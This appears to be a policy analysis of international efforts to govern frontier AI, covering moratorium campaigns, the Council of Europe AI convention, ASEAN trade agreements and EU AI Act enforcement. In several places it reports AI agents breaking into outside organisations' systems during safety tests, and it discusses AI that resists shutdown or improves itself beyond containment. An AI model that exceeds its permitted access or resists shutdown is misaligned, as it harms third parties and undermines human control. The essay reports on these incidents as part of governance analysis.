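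Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, note that if campaigners object to autonomous weapons because the weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers, better technology could remove the objection. They prefer to argue that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. With frontier AI, the main worry is that models will become too capable for people to control, so technical progress could strengthen the case for rules, unless safety improves as quickly. But the dignity argument has little force against a model that writes software.

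Another weakness was that killer robots seemed like science fiction. Critics say the same about "superintelligence", AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. The break-ins of 2026 gave campaigners real incidents to cite, though these were far less serious than the harms they warn about.

Rosert and Sauer also found in 2020 that no influential state was leading the effort on autonomous weapons. Norway and Finland have since taken a similar role on frontier AI, but they have asked for testing and common standards, not a ban. Rosert and Sauer cite a theory that a norm starts to spread quickly once about a third of all states, or roughly 64 countries, support it. Only 22 leaders had endorsed the Norwegian and Finnish call when Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported its launch.

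Kamnerdrat reports that leaders of the killer robots campaign wanted to talk only about protecting civilians and pressed allied scientists to drop their arguments about arms races, which alienated some of the scientists. Campaigners on frontier AI face a similar choice between stressing human extinction and stressing fraud and lost jobs. The moratorium statement includes both, which makes for a broad coalition but a less simple message than "ban landmines".

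### What campaigners have asked for

In the first big appeal, a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. The letter had no impact on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Later campaigns have asked for more specific things.

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, according to CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. Fast Company (2025) counts more than 200 signatories and 70 partner organisations. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that the signatories included ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories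 ask governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make these "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The lines would forbid both dangerous uses of AI and dangerous behaviour by AI systems. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* describes a gentler proposal, in which international forums would endorse the lines by 2026 and a binding treaty would eventually follow.

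The campaign almost certainly missed its target. With three months left, the Call for Control was the most visible response from governments. It is not binding, does not specify which capabilities would trigger action and only asks UN members to explore a new institution. In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's reply, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' words but said the situation required "practical solutions". States also missed the same 2026 deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had requested in 2023.

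In its October 2025 superintelligence statement, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported over 1,500 signatories, including the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was not really a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In March 2026 another coalition repeated the demand and asked for a ban on systems that replicate themselves or resist shutdown, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

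In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading technology companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic replied sympathetically. The letter was easier for the companies to support because it asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. It went to the one government with direct authority over most frontier developers.

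On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called on governments to halt the development, financing and sale of frontier models and to begin negotiating a treaty (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). They told companies to stop immediately and asked investors to withhold money, as the campaign against cluster munitions had done. The halt would last until five conditions were in place: independent certification, disclosure of incidents and safety spending, legal liability for companies and executives, a ban on capabilities nobody can reliably control, and strict limits in critical sectors such as health and finance.

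No government appears to have imposed the moratorium, and the large developers do not seem to have responded to it publicly. Five of those developers and Nvidia have signed the voluntary White House accord, but the campaigners consider voluntary commitments insufficient.

The letter of 13 October 2026 came from specialists and concerned a specific failure. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* gives around 400 signatories, while dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* gives 463, from 34 countries. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among them. They asked organisations that build or test AI capable of hacking to "air-gap" it, or cut it off from outside networks, by default. They also wanted an international body to set containment standards, keep a register of failures and eventually publish it.

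Reactions to the letter were mixed. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said four days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has described such incidents as mainly engineering failures. His view is a reason to doubt predictions of extinction, but it hardly counts against the letter, which calls for better engineering. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was meanwhile discussing an international technology stability council, according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* on the Russian trade site iXBT.

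### A worked example: banning runaway self-improvement

One demand in the moratorium statement is specific enough to examine as a treaty ban. The demand is for governments to prohibit "recursive self-improvement that could outrun our ability to contain it". In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better one, which then helps build an even better one.

The words "could outrun" make the ban depend on a prediction. A developer that trusts its own safeguards would say that the ban does not cover its system, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise before an accident. A campaign can still succeed if it starts with vague wording. The Oslo process began with the phrase "unacceptable harm" and ended with a technical definition, and AI negotiators would need a similar definition.

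They could forbid anyone to use an AI system in developing a more capable one. This rule would be clear, but it would stop an engineer at an AI company, and perhaps a university researcher, from using a coding assistant. Most of the work it banned to prevent the dangerous work would be harmless.

A narrower rule would forbid an AI system from designing and training its successor without human approval. A company could comply by having an employee approve changes without understanding them. The draft definition of autonomous weapons has a similar gap for software that only proposes targets.

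A more promising version would require outside approval for any training run above a set amount of computing power if AI systems had done most of the design work. Inspectors could estimate the computing power, because very large runs need very large data centres, but they would need the company's internal records to judge whether AI systems had done most of the design work. Copying the "designed to" wording from the ban on blinding lasers would not help, because it would miss a model that began improving itself without anyone intending it to.

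The companies that might have to change their work are mainly in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and China (DeepSeek and others). If both countries stayed out, a treaty might still apply to Google DeepMind's staff in London and Mistral in Paris, provided that Britain and France joined. Nearly every other party would comply without changing anything. A clause against assistance could have a small additional effect by stopping data centres in member states from taking part in a prohibited training run for a foreign company.

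The proposal does have one advantage over a moratorium on all frontier AI, because stigma could attach more easily to runaway self-improvement than to frontier models in general. Few governments would publicly defend a right to build a system that nobody can control, and hospitals and schools would lose nothing they use now. But the stigma would attach only to the extreme case, and developers would say that their own work was nothing like it.

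Rosert and Sauer recommended a positive duty to keep humans in control of autonomous weapons instead of a ban on a category of weapons. The scientists' air-gap proposal applies this approach to AI. An inspector can check whether a test system has a network connection, and the proposal responds to break-ins with known victims. Negotiators would still have to decide which models count as capable of hacking, though tests can help. The duty would not address dangers that don't depend on a network connection, and it would bind a laboratory in California only if the United States joined or the company had another reason to comply.

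## Which treaties already bind states on AI?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first treaty to set general rules for AI, is not yet in force. Twenty states, including the United States, have signed it, as has the European Union, the only signatory to have ratified it. No trade agreement that mentions AI restricts the development of frontier models. Several digital trade agreements are in force, but their binding obligations concern matters such as data flows, and their AI provisions mostly encourage governments to cooperate.

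Older treaties apply to AI without mentioning it. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a protester's rights to privacy and free expression. The police had apparently used facial recognition to identify him and then to arrest him in the Moscow metro. Human rights treaties can limit a government's use of AI, but they contain little about how a company trains a model.

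### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In 2019 it set up a committee to study whether an AI treaty was feasible, and a second committee took over the work in 2022. Foreign ministers adopted the treaty in May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius that September.

The convention defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, which clearly covers frontier models. Parties must protect human rights and democratic processes, and follow principles on dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* gives labelling AI-generated content as an example of the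 transparency duties. Most of the principles leave governments a lot of discretion. Article 12, for example, requires them to promote reliability "as appropriate".

The duties on risk are more specific. Under Article 16, each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must take account of how severe and likely the harm is, and must include monitoring and documentation. "Where appropriate", they must also require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. Each party must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but decides for itself which ones.

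Articles 14 and 15 deal with remedies. Suppose a welfare agency uses AI to decide whose benefits to stop. If the system could significantly affect human rights, the government must make sure that the agency documents the system, that claimants get enough information to contest the decision, and that they can complain to a competent authority.

### What it leaves out

The Council of Europe's AI convention does not cover national defence. This was hardly a concession to any one government, because the Council's founding statute of 1949 already excludes defence from its work. A party also does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect the party's democratic institutions. In practice, each government will probably decide for itself which activities qualify.

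The most important exclusion for frontier AI is research. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), a page by a civil society group, describes a treaty that covers AI from design to decommissioning. But Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train the world's most capable model before most of the convention's duties applied.

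The exception for testing could still matter. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and a lawyer could argue that an exercise exposing other people's private data has the potential to interfere with their rights. But even if the United States ratified the convention, it would have considerable freedom in how it treats private companies.

### Private companies and the American role

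The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later.

The three declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* show how differently parties can treat private actors. Norway will apply the main obligations to them. Ukraine has chosen other measures but does not specify them. The EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act to companies that place AI systems on its market, make them available or use them there. Its declaration does not mention the training of models that are never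 marketed, made available or used in the EU.

Much of this flexibility is due to the United States. Data Phoenix, a newsletter, lists it among 11 non-member states that took part in the drafting, along with Canada, Japan, Israel, Mexico, Australia and others. As an observer it had no vote when the foreign ministers adopted the text, but other governments wanted its signature. The news site Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the United States had persuaded the committee to move the detailed drafting into a group for governments only, so that NGOs would not see US negotiating positions. Data Phoenix counts 68representatives of civil society, academia, industry and international organisations who were closely involved, but they were not necessarily present for the detailed drafting.

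A year later Euractiv reported that the United States wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a party chose to add companies, and that the European Commission was preparing to resist. The final clause is a compromise. A party cannot ignore private companies, as the American proposal would have allowed, but it does not have to give people the same protection from a bank's software as from a welfare agency's.

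Critics thought the negotiators had conceded too much. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned in March 2024 that the convention's general and largely declaratory provisions would lead countries to apply it differently. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law who had helped draft the convention, told Reuters that the text was "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she doubted it could be enforced effectively.

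Officials were more positive. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's secretary general, called it a "first-of-its-kind, global treaty", according to TRT World. North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, welcomed much the same feature that Fanucci had criticised. When his country signed, he praised the treaty's flexibility because states could fit the measures to their own legal systems, the local news site Meta.mk reported.

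Including a leading developer state seems to have weakened this treaty, at least as it applies to private companies. The United States did not sign the landmine ban after the drafters refused the exceptions it wanted. It signed the AI convention on the first day, after the drafters accommodated it, but two years later it has not ratified. So far the concession has achieved very little, especially now that the American government rejects global control of AI.

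The United States does not deserve all the blame. The EU's AI Act also has exemptions for military and national security uses, so European governments had their own interest in keeping these out of the text. A stricter text might also have put off other states, such as Japan or the United Kingdom. The compromise still leaves willing governments free to do more, as Norway's declaration shows.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

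As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe member states, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June 2026. China is not on the list, and neither are six of the 11 non-member states that helped write the text, including Australia and Mexico.

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three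 member states will probably have to come from elsewhere in Europe.

Five ratifications is a low threshold. The landmine treaty collected 40 in less than a year, while the AI convention is still four short of five after two years. The delay may have ordinary causes. Filkov said North Macedonia would first analyse its own law and bring it into line. But a government that urgently wanted the treaty would probably have finished by now.

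Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will discuss how well it is working, recommend how to interpret it and help to settle disputes. The conference cannot inspect laboratories or fine governments. Each party must report within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must have at least one independent domestic body to check compliance.

### ASEAN's digital agreement

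Regional groups may be able to move faster than global ones. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* argues that superpower rivalry has stalled global rules, while groups such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) are moving quickly enough to "make rules stick". According to a Chinese digest of the essay, Huxiu's *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026), small groups with similar views agree sooner, and a government that breaks AI rules written into a trade agreement risks losing trade benefits.

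The main example is ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), which its members signed in Manila on 14 November 2026. The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026) describes it as the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It is due to enter into force 180 days after signing, on 13 May 2027. That date may not apply to every member. A Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld that her country would have to ratify the agreement.

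AI is a small part of DEFA. ASEAN (2026) lists AI as an example of an emerging technology, among subjects such as electronic payments and digital identity. In SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing* (2026), Allan Gepty, a Philippine trade undersecretary, said DEFA would set common rules on e-commerce and data protection but described its AI content as "cooperation". He added that AI agreements among ASEAN members usually concern skills and training, and that governments would have to negotiate specific projects after DEFA takes effect.

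Other parts of the agreement are firmer. techUK's *ASEAN Concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* reports that DEFA bans import duties on digital transmissions, though Indonesia kept the right to require customs declarations. DEFA is binding and mentions AI, but that does not make it a binding agreement on AI safety.

ASEAN's digital framework could become more demanding. In *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada*, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada expects later protocols to fill in the framework. It also describes the "ASEAN Minus X" approach, in which members that are ready go ahead and the others follow later. Five ASEAN states could in principle agree on common tests for AI models without waiting for all 11, although nobody appears to have proposed this.

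ASEAN's existing approach to AI is voluntary, and its 2024 guide on AI governance and ethics has no legal force. According to an earlier Lowy Institute article, this approach has let each country go its own way, "albeit at a cost". In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) studied 1,041 policy documents from major international bodies and found that they were converging on priorities such as accountability and data protection. This agreement does not give anyone a legal duty to act on those priorities. Turbov also overstates the force of a voluntary guide when he writes that ASEAN "mandates" telling citizens when AI affects decisions about them.

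### Singapore, Australia and the limits of trade remedies

Singapore has negotiated separate digital economy agreements with several partners. The Lowy essay recommends its agreement with Australia, in force since December 2020, as a template. That agreement bars either government from restricting cross-border transfers of business data without a legitimate reason. On AI, the two governments must share research and industry practices, and they "shall endeavour" to promote frameworks for safe and responsible use. A digital agreement between Singapore and the European Free Trade Association also includes cooperation on responsible AI, according to EIAS's *From Connectivity to Compliance*.

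"Shall endeavour" creates a legal duty to try, which a government could hardly break without refusing to act at all. The Lowy proposal would make AI rules as firm as the rules on data and possibly extend them to the CPTPP, a trade agreement that includes the United Kingdom and countries around the Pacific.

Suppose Australia and Singapore each promised to require outside testing before a company released a frontier model. If Australia thought Singapore was not enforcing this, it would normally ask for consultations and then for a panel of arbitrators. If Singapore lost and still did nothing, Australia could withdraw trade benefits, for instance by charging tariffs on Singaporean goods.

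Australia could bring the complaint against Singapore, but not against the company or the United States. Trade panels also tend to measure harm by lost trade, and a government's failure to test AI models may not reduce its partner's exports.

Something similar happened with labour rights. The United States brought a case against Guatemala under a Central American trade agreement, arguing that Guatemala did not enforce its own labour laws. In 2017 the panel accepted that Guatemala had failed to protect some workers, but ruled against the United States because it had not proved a sustained pattern of failures that affected trade. To avoid this result, the drafters of an AI clause would have to specify that failure to test is itself a breach.

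Trade agreements can also restrict regulators. The Singapore–Australia agreement generally bars either government from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling its software, though it allows access for investigations and inspections. A government that wanted to examine every frontier model before sale would have to check that its rule fell within this exception. *What can China-US cooperation contribute* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, warns that very strict regional rules could become market barriers. China has an interest in keeping those markets open to its own models, but safety rules can indeed conflict with free trade.

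Governments can also close their markets without a treaty. Huxiu reports that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, after people used it to make deepfakes. They did so under their own powers while DEFA was still unsigned.

### Africa and Latin America

The African Union's Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, known as the Malabo Convention, covers some uses of AI. It took effect in June 2023, after 15 states had ratified it. It protects people from decisions that have legal or other significant effects on them and rest solely on automated processing that evaluates them personally. Someone rejected for a loan solely by software could rely on this rule if their country had ratified the convention and put it into domestic law.

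The African Union's continental AI strategy of 2024 is not binding. That year, African leaders also adopted a digital trade protocol with a clause on emerging technologies, but it can bind only the states that ratify it. Turbov thinks the African Union's influence comes from its demand for a part in writing global rules instead of accepting imported ones. That may be a reasonable strategy for a continent with little computing power, though it has not yet produced legal duties on frontier AI.

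In Latin America, Chile is bound by the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which it negotiated with Singapore and New Zealand and which South Korea later joined. The parties "shall endeavour" to promote ethical frameworks for AI. China applied to join in 2021, which suggests that it did not expect much trouble from the AI clause. Uruguay is the only Latin American state to have signed the Council of Europe convention.

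### Which of these texts restricts frontier AI?

None of these treaties restricts the development of frontier models. They don't set a capability threshold, limit the computing power used in training, or require developers to get permission before training a model.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Main provision on AI | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Not in force | Manage risks and provide remedies | Duty, with a choice of method for private companies |
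| Malabo Convention | In force since 2023 | Limits on fully automated decisions about people | Duty |
| Singapore–Australia agreement | In force since 2020 | Share practices and promote safe use | Cooperation |
| Digital Economy Partnership Agreement | In force since 2021 | Promote ethical frameworks | Cooperation |
| ASEAN's DEFA | Signed, due in force in May 2027 | Work together on emerging technologies | Cooperation |
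| ASEAN guide and African Union strategy | Published in 2024 | Recommendations | Non-binding |

The Council of Europe convention comes closest because it has a clause on testing before first use. Norway could ratify it and then require an outside test of any frontier model before a company offered it to Norwegians. The convention would give such a law some international backing and might make it harder for other parties to the convention to call the law unreasonable. But Norway could pass the same law without the convention, and either way its main leverage over an American company would be the company's wish to sell in Norway.

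## Can the European Union bind foreign developers?

The European Union already binds foreign developers for the models they sell in Europe. Its AI Act sets market access rules for general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine foreign companies that break them. The Act does much less to constrain a model that a California laboratory uses only internally, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers such a model at all.

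### What the AI Act requires

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act covers providers (its word for developers) that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, including those based outside the EU. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models.

Article 51 presumes that a model is capable enough to carry systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common way to estimate this total is to multiply the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold.

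To keep the threshold current, the Act lets the Commission designate models below it and requires the Commission to change the number when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

Article 53 sets duties for developers of all general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties unless they carry systemic risk, so a Chinese frontier model with systemic risk must meet all four even if anyone can download it.

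Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Article 54 also requires a foreign developer to appoint a representative in the EU before offering a model there. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the Commission's questions. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the Commission why. The representative gives the Commission a contact in Europe but does not control the developer.

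The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. It can demand information and test a model itself. Under Article 93, the Commission can also "request" that a company reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw or recall it. A company that ignores the request risks a fine. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations. (The 7% ceiling that press reports sometimes give applies to uses of AI that the Act bans outright.) Fines are easiest to collect from a company with offices and customers in Europe. American courts generally do not enforce foreign penalties, so a developer with nothing in Europe would mainly risk losing access to the European market.

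### A voluntary code with legal consequences

Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for the most advanced.

Companies do not have to sign the code, but it is a good example of a quasi-binding rule because signing brings legal benefits. According to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the code, while other companies must show other adequate means of compliance. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine.

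The safety chapter is fairly demanding. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes a measure under which signatories go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They must also treat a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of such risks. But each company makes the initial judgment about its own model.

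The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab48. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No major Chinese developer was on the list the Commission published that August. Meta still has to obey the Act, as does any Chinese company that offers its models in the EU.

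The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reports that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had called the code unworkable, and that Mistral was among more than 45 companies asking for a two-year delay to the Act. Google and Mistral signed the code within weeks, which suggests that at least some of the complaints were bargaining.

Chatham House, a London policy institute, is more critical of the code, describing it as highly contested and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published their own safety frameworks before the code existed, so their compliance may partly reflect what they were already doing. But the Commission can now ask for evidence and fine a company for breaking the legal duties behind the code.

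### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission had an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official as saying that both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public. The reporting duty already applied, although the Commission could not yet impose fines. Both companies may have preferred to tell the Commission themselves even without that duty.

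On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets: one covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release, and the other, on copyright, went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) puts the total at more than 30 companies, whereas Mondaq gives that number for the copyright requests alone. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

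cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that in October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests for information. Such a request is an earlier step than an investigation, although some outlets called it one, and does not mean that the Commission has found a breach. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model. etailment's *KI-Anbieter erhalten erste AI-Act-Anfragen* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for such evaluations.

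The European Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these rules or taken a model off the market, which is not surprising after a few months. It describes technical talks with companies as its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers when talks are not enough. Models on sale before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

### The omnibus and American pressure

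The EU's "digital omnibus" on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, entered into force six days before enforcement began. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that, from 2 December 2026, the omnibus also bans systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

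The omnibus did not change the computing threshold, the duties on general-purpose models or the maximum fine. It also gave the AI Office more power over AI products made by the developer of the underlying model, such as a frontier laboratory's chatbot. So the EU relaxed its timetable mainly for ordinary business software, while the rules for frontier developers took effect on schedule.

The United States has objected to European digital rules for years, and did so more forcefully after President Trump returned to office. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code of practice, Bloomberg reported. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In December the Commission fined X, the social network, €120 million under the EU's law on online platforms. Later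 that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States.

American pressure has not stopped the Commission from fining American companies. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. The Associated Press reports that large EU fines on American companies have irked Trump (*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, KIRO 7). He could retaliate with tariffs on goods unrelated to AI, such as cars or wine, so the Commission has to consider that risk as well as the merits of a case.

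It is difficult to say how much Washington influenced the omnibus. Chatham House lists fear of an American backlash alongside industry pressure and worries about European growth. The companies that asked for a delay in 2025 included Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Lufthansa, which had their own reasons.

### Testing the Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules that companies follow worldwide without any treaty. She names five conditions for it: a large market, the capacity to regulate, strict rules, targets of regulation that cannot move away, and products that companies prefer not to vary by market. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

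The EU has about 450 million mostly wealthy consumers, and a company that wants to be the world's main supplier of AI would be reluctant to lose them. But a developer that is short of computing power could sell the capacity now serving Europeans to customers elsewhere, so leaving would cost it less than its current European revenue.

The EU has more regulatory capacity than any other government outside the states that lead AI development, except perhaps the United Kingdom, which has a strong testing institute but no comparable law. The AI Office was hiring 38 more people as enforcement began, and a scientific panel of 60 experts advises it. However, Chatham House puts funding to implement and enforce the AI Act at €1 billion, and says that regulators largely depend on what developers tell them or choose to share.

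**Strict rules.** The Act's written requirements are stricter than those of the American federal government, which relies on voluntary commitments. Bradford's condition also includes political will, and the EU has not yet shown that it would order a popular American model off the market.

Developers cannot move their European customers elsewhere, so a European rule on sales is hard to avoid. They can train models almost anywhere, though, so a European limit on training would probably just push the training outside Europe.

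**Indivisible products.** Whether this condition holds depends on the duty. A developer cannot protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft for Europeans only, and testing the same model twice would waste money, so these duties should benefit users everywhere. Labels, content filters and release dates, however, are easy to vary by country.

Bradford also distinguishes between companies that follow EU rules outside the EU and governments that copy those rules. Chatham House writes that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI", but its evidence is mostly about governments, many of which have turned away from strict regulation or made separate arrangements with Washington or Beijing. Companies could apply European safety tests worldwide even if no government elsewhere copied the Act.

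### Comply, split or leave?

Suppose an invented American developer, Northlight, has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and so faces a maximum fine of €600 million. It earns €3 billion a year from customers in the EU. Serving them uses €2 billion worth of computing power and staff that it could use elsewhere, so leaving would cost it about €1 billion a year. Instead of leaving, it could make a separate version of its model for the EU, or apply EU rules to a single version worldwide.

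The table gives invented costs in millions of euros a year.

| Case | Maximum fine | Leaving the EU | Separate EU version | One version for everyone | Cheapest lawful choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule requires more safety tests | 600 | 1,000 | 150 | 100 | One version for everyone |
| The rule delays each release by two months | 600 | 1,000 | 150 | 800 | Separate EU version |
| The same delay, but Northlight has few EU customers | 600 | 80 | 150 | 800 | Leaving the EU |
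| The same delay, and a separate version needs new training | 600 | 1,000 | 700 | 800 | Separate EU version |

The Brussels effect occurs only with the extra safety tests. When the rule delays releases, European users get a different product or none, and everyone else gets the model without the European safeguards. A large market is enough to make Northlight comply in Europe, but the company will comply worldwide only if offering one version is cheaper than offering two.

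In the last case, the maximum fine of €600 million is less than the €700 million a separate version would cost. But the Commission can also have the model withdrawn. Together, the fine and the withdrawal would cost Northlight €1.6 billion, so the separate version would be the better choice.

Northlight will also consider its chances of being caught. Skipping the extra tests would save it €100 million. If it expected only the maximum fine, it would comply when it thought the chance of punishment was more than one in six. If it also expected to lose the EU market for a year, it would comply when the chance was more than one in 16. The Commission's willingness to withdraw a model may therefore affect the company's decision more than the size of the fine.

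### Delayed and withheld releases

Developers have already delayed releasing AI products in the EU. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and the United Kingdom in March 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information. OpenAI released Sora, its video generator, in December 2024, and EU users got it about two months later.

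In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the unpredictable regulatory environment. Its licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 then denied EU-based companies the rights to the multimodal models, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with them.

These cases show that companies can treat Europe separately when they want to. They are weaker evidence about the AI Act, because they all came before its duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the disputes over Bard and Meta's models were mainly about personal data. Most were also delays rather than permanent refusals, so they fit Northlight's choice of a separate version better than its choice to leave.

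### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it at all. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release in March 2023. A developer might use such a model to help build the next one, which is where some researchers expect the most serious loss of human control.

On the narrow reading, the Act does not cover general-purpose models before their release, because Article 2 applies to models that a company places on the EU market. The Act's definition of general-purpose models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, gives this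 reading.

Pistillo, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out the case for a broader reading but acknowledges that the question is open. Article 2 also covers AI systems, meaning a model together with the software that makes it usable. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use in the Union", so letting engineers in Dublin use an internal coding agent could count as doing so. The Act could also apply if staff in California ran the system and colleagues in the EU used its output.

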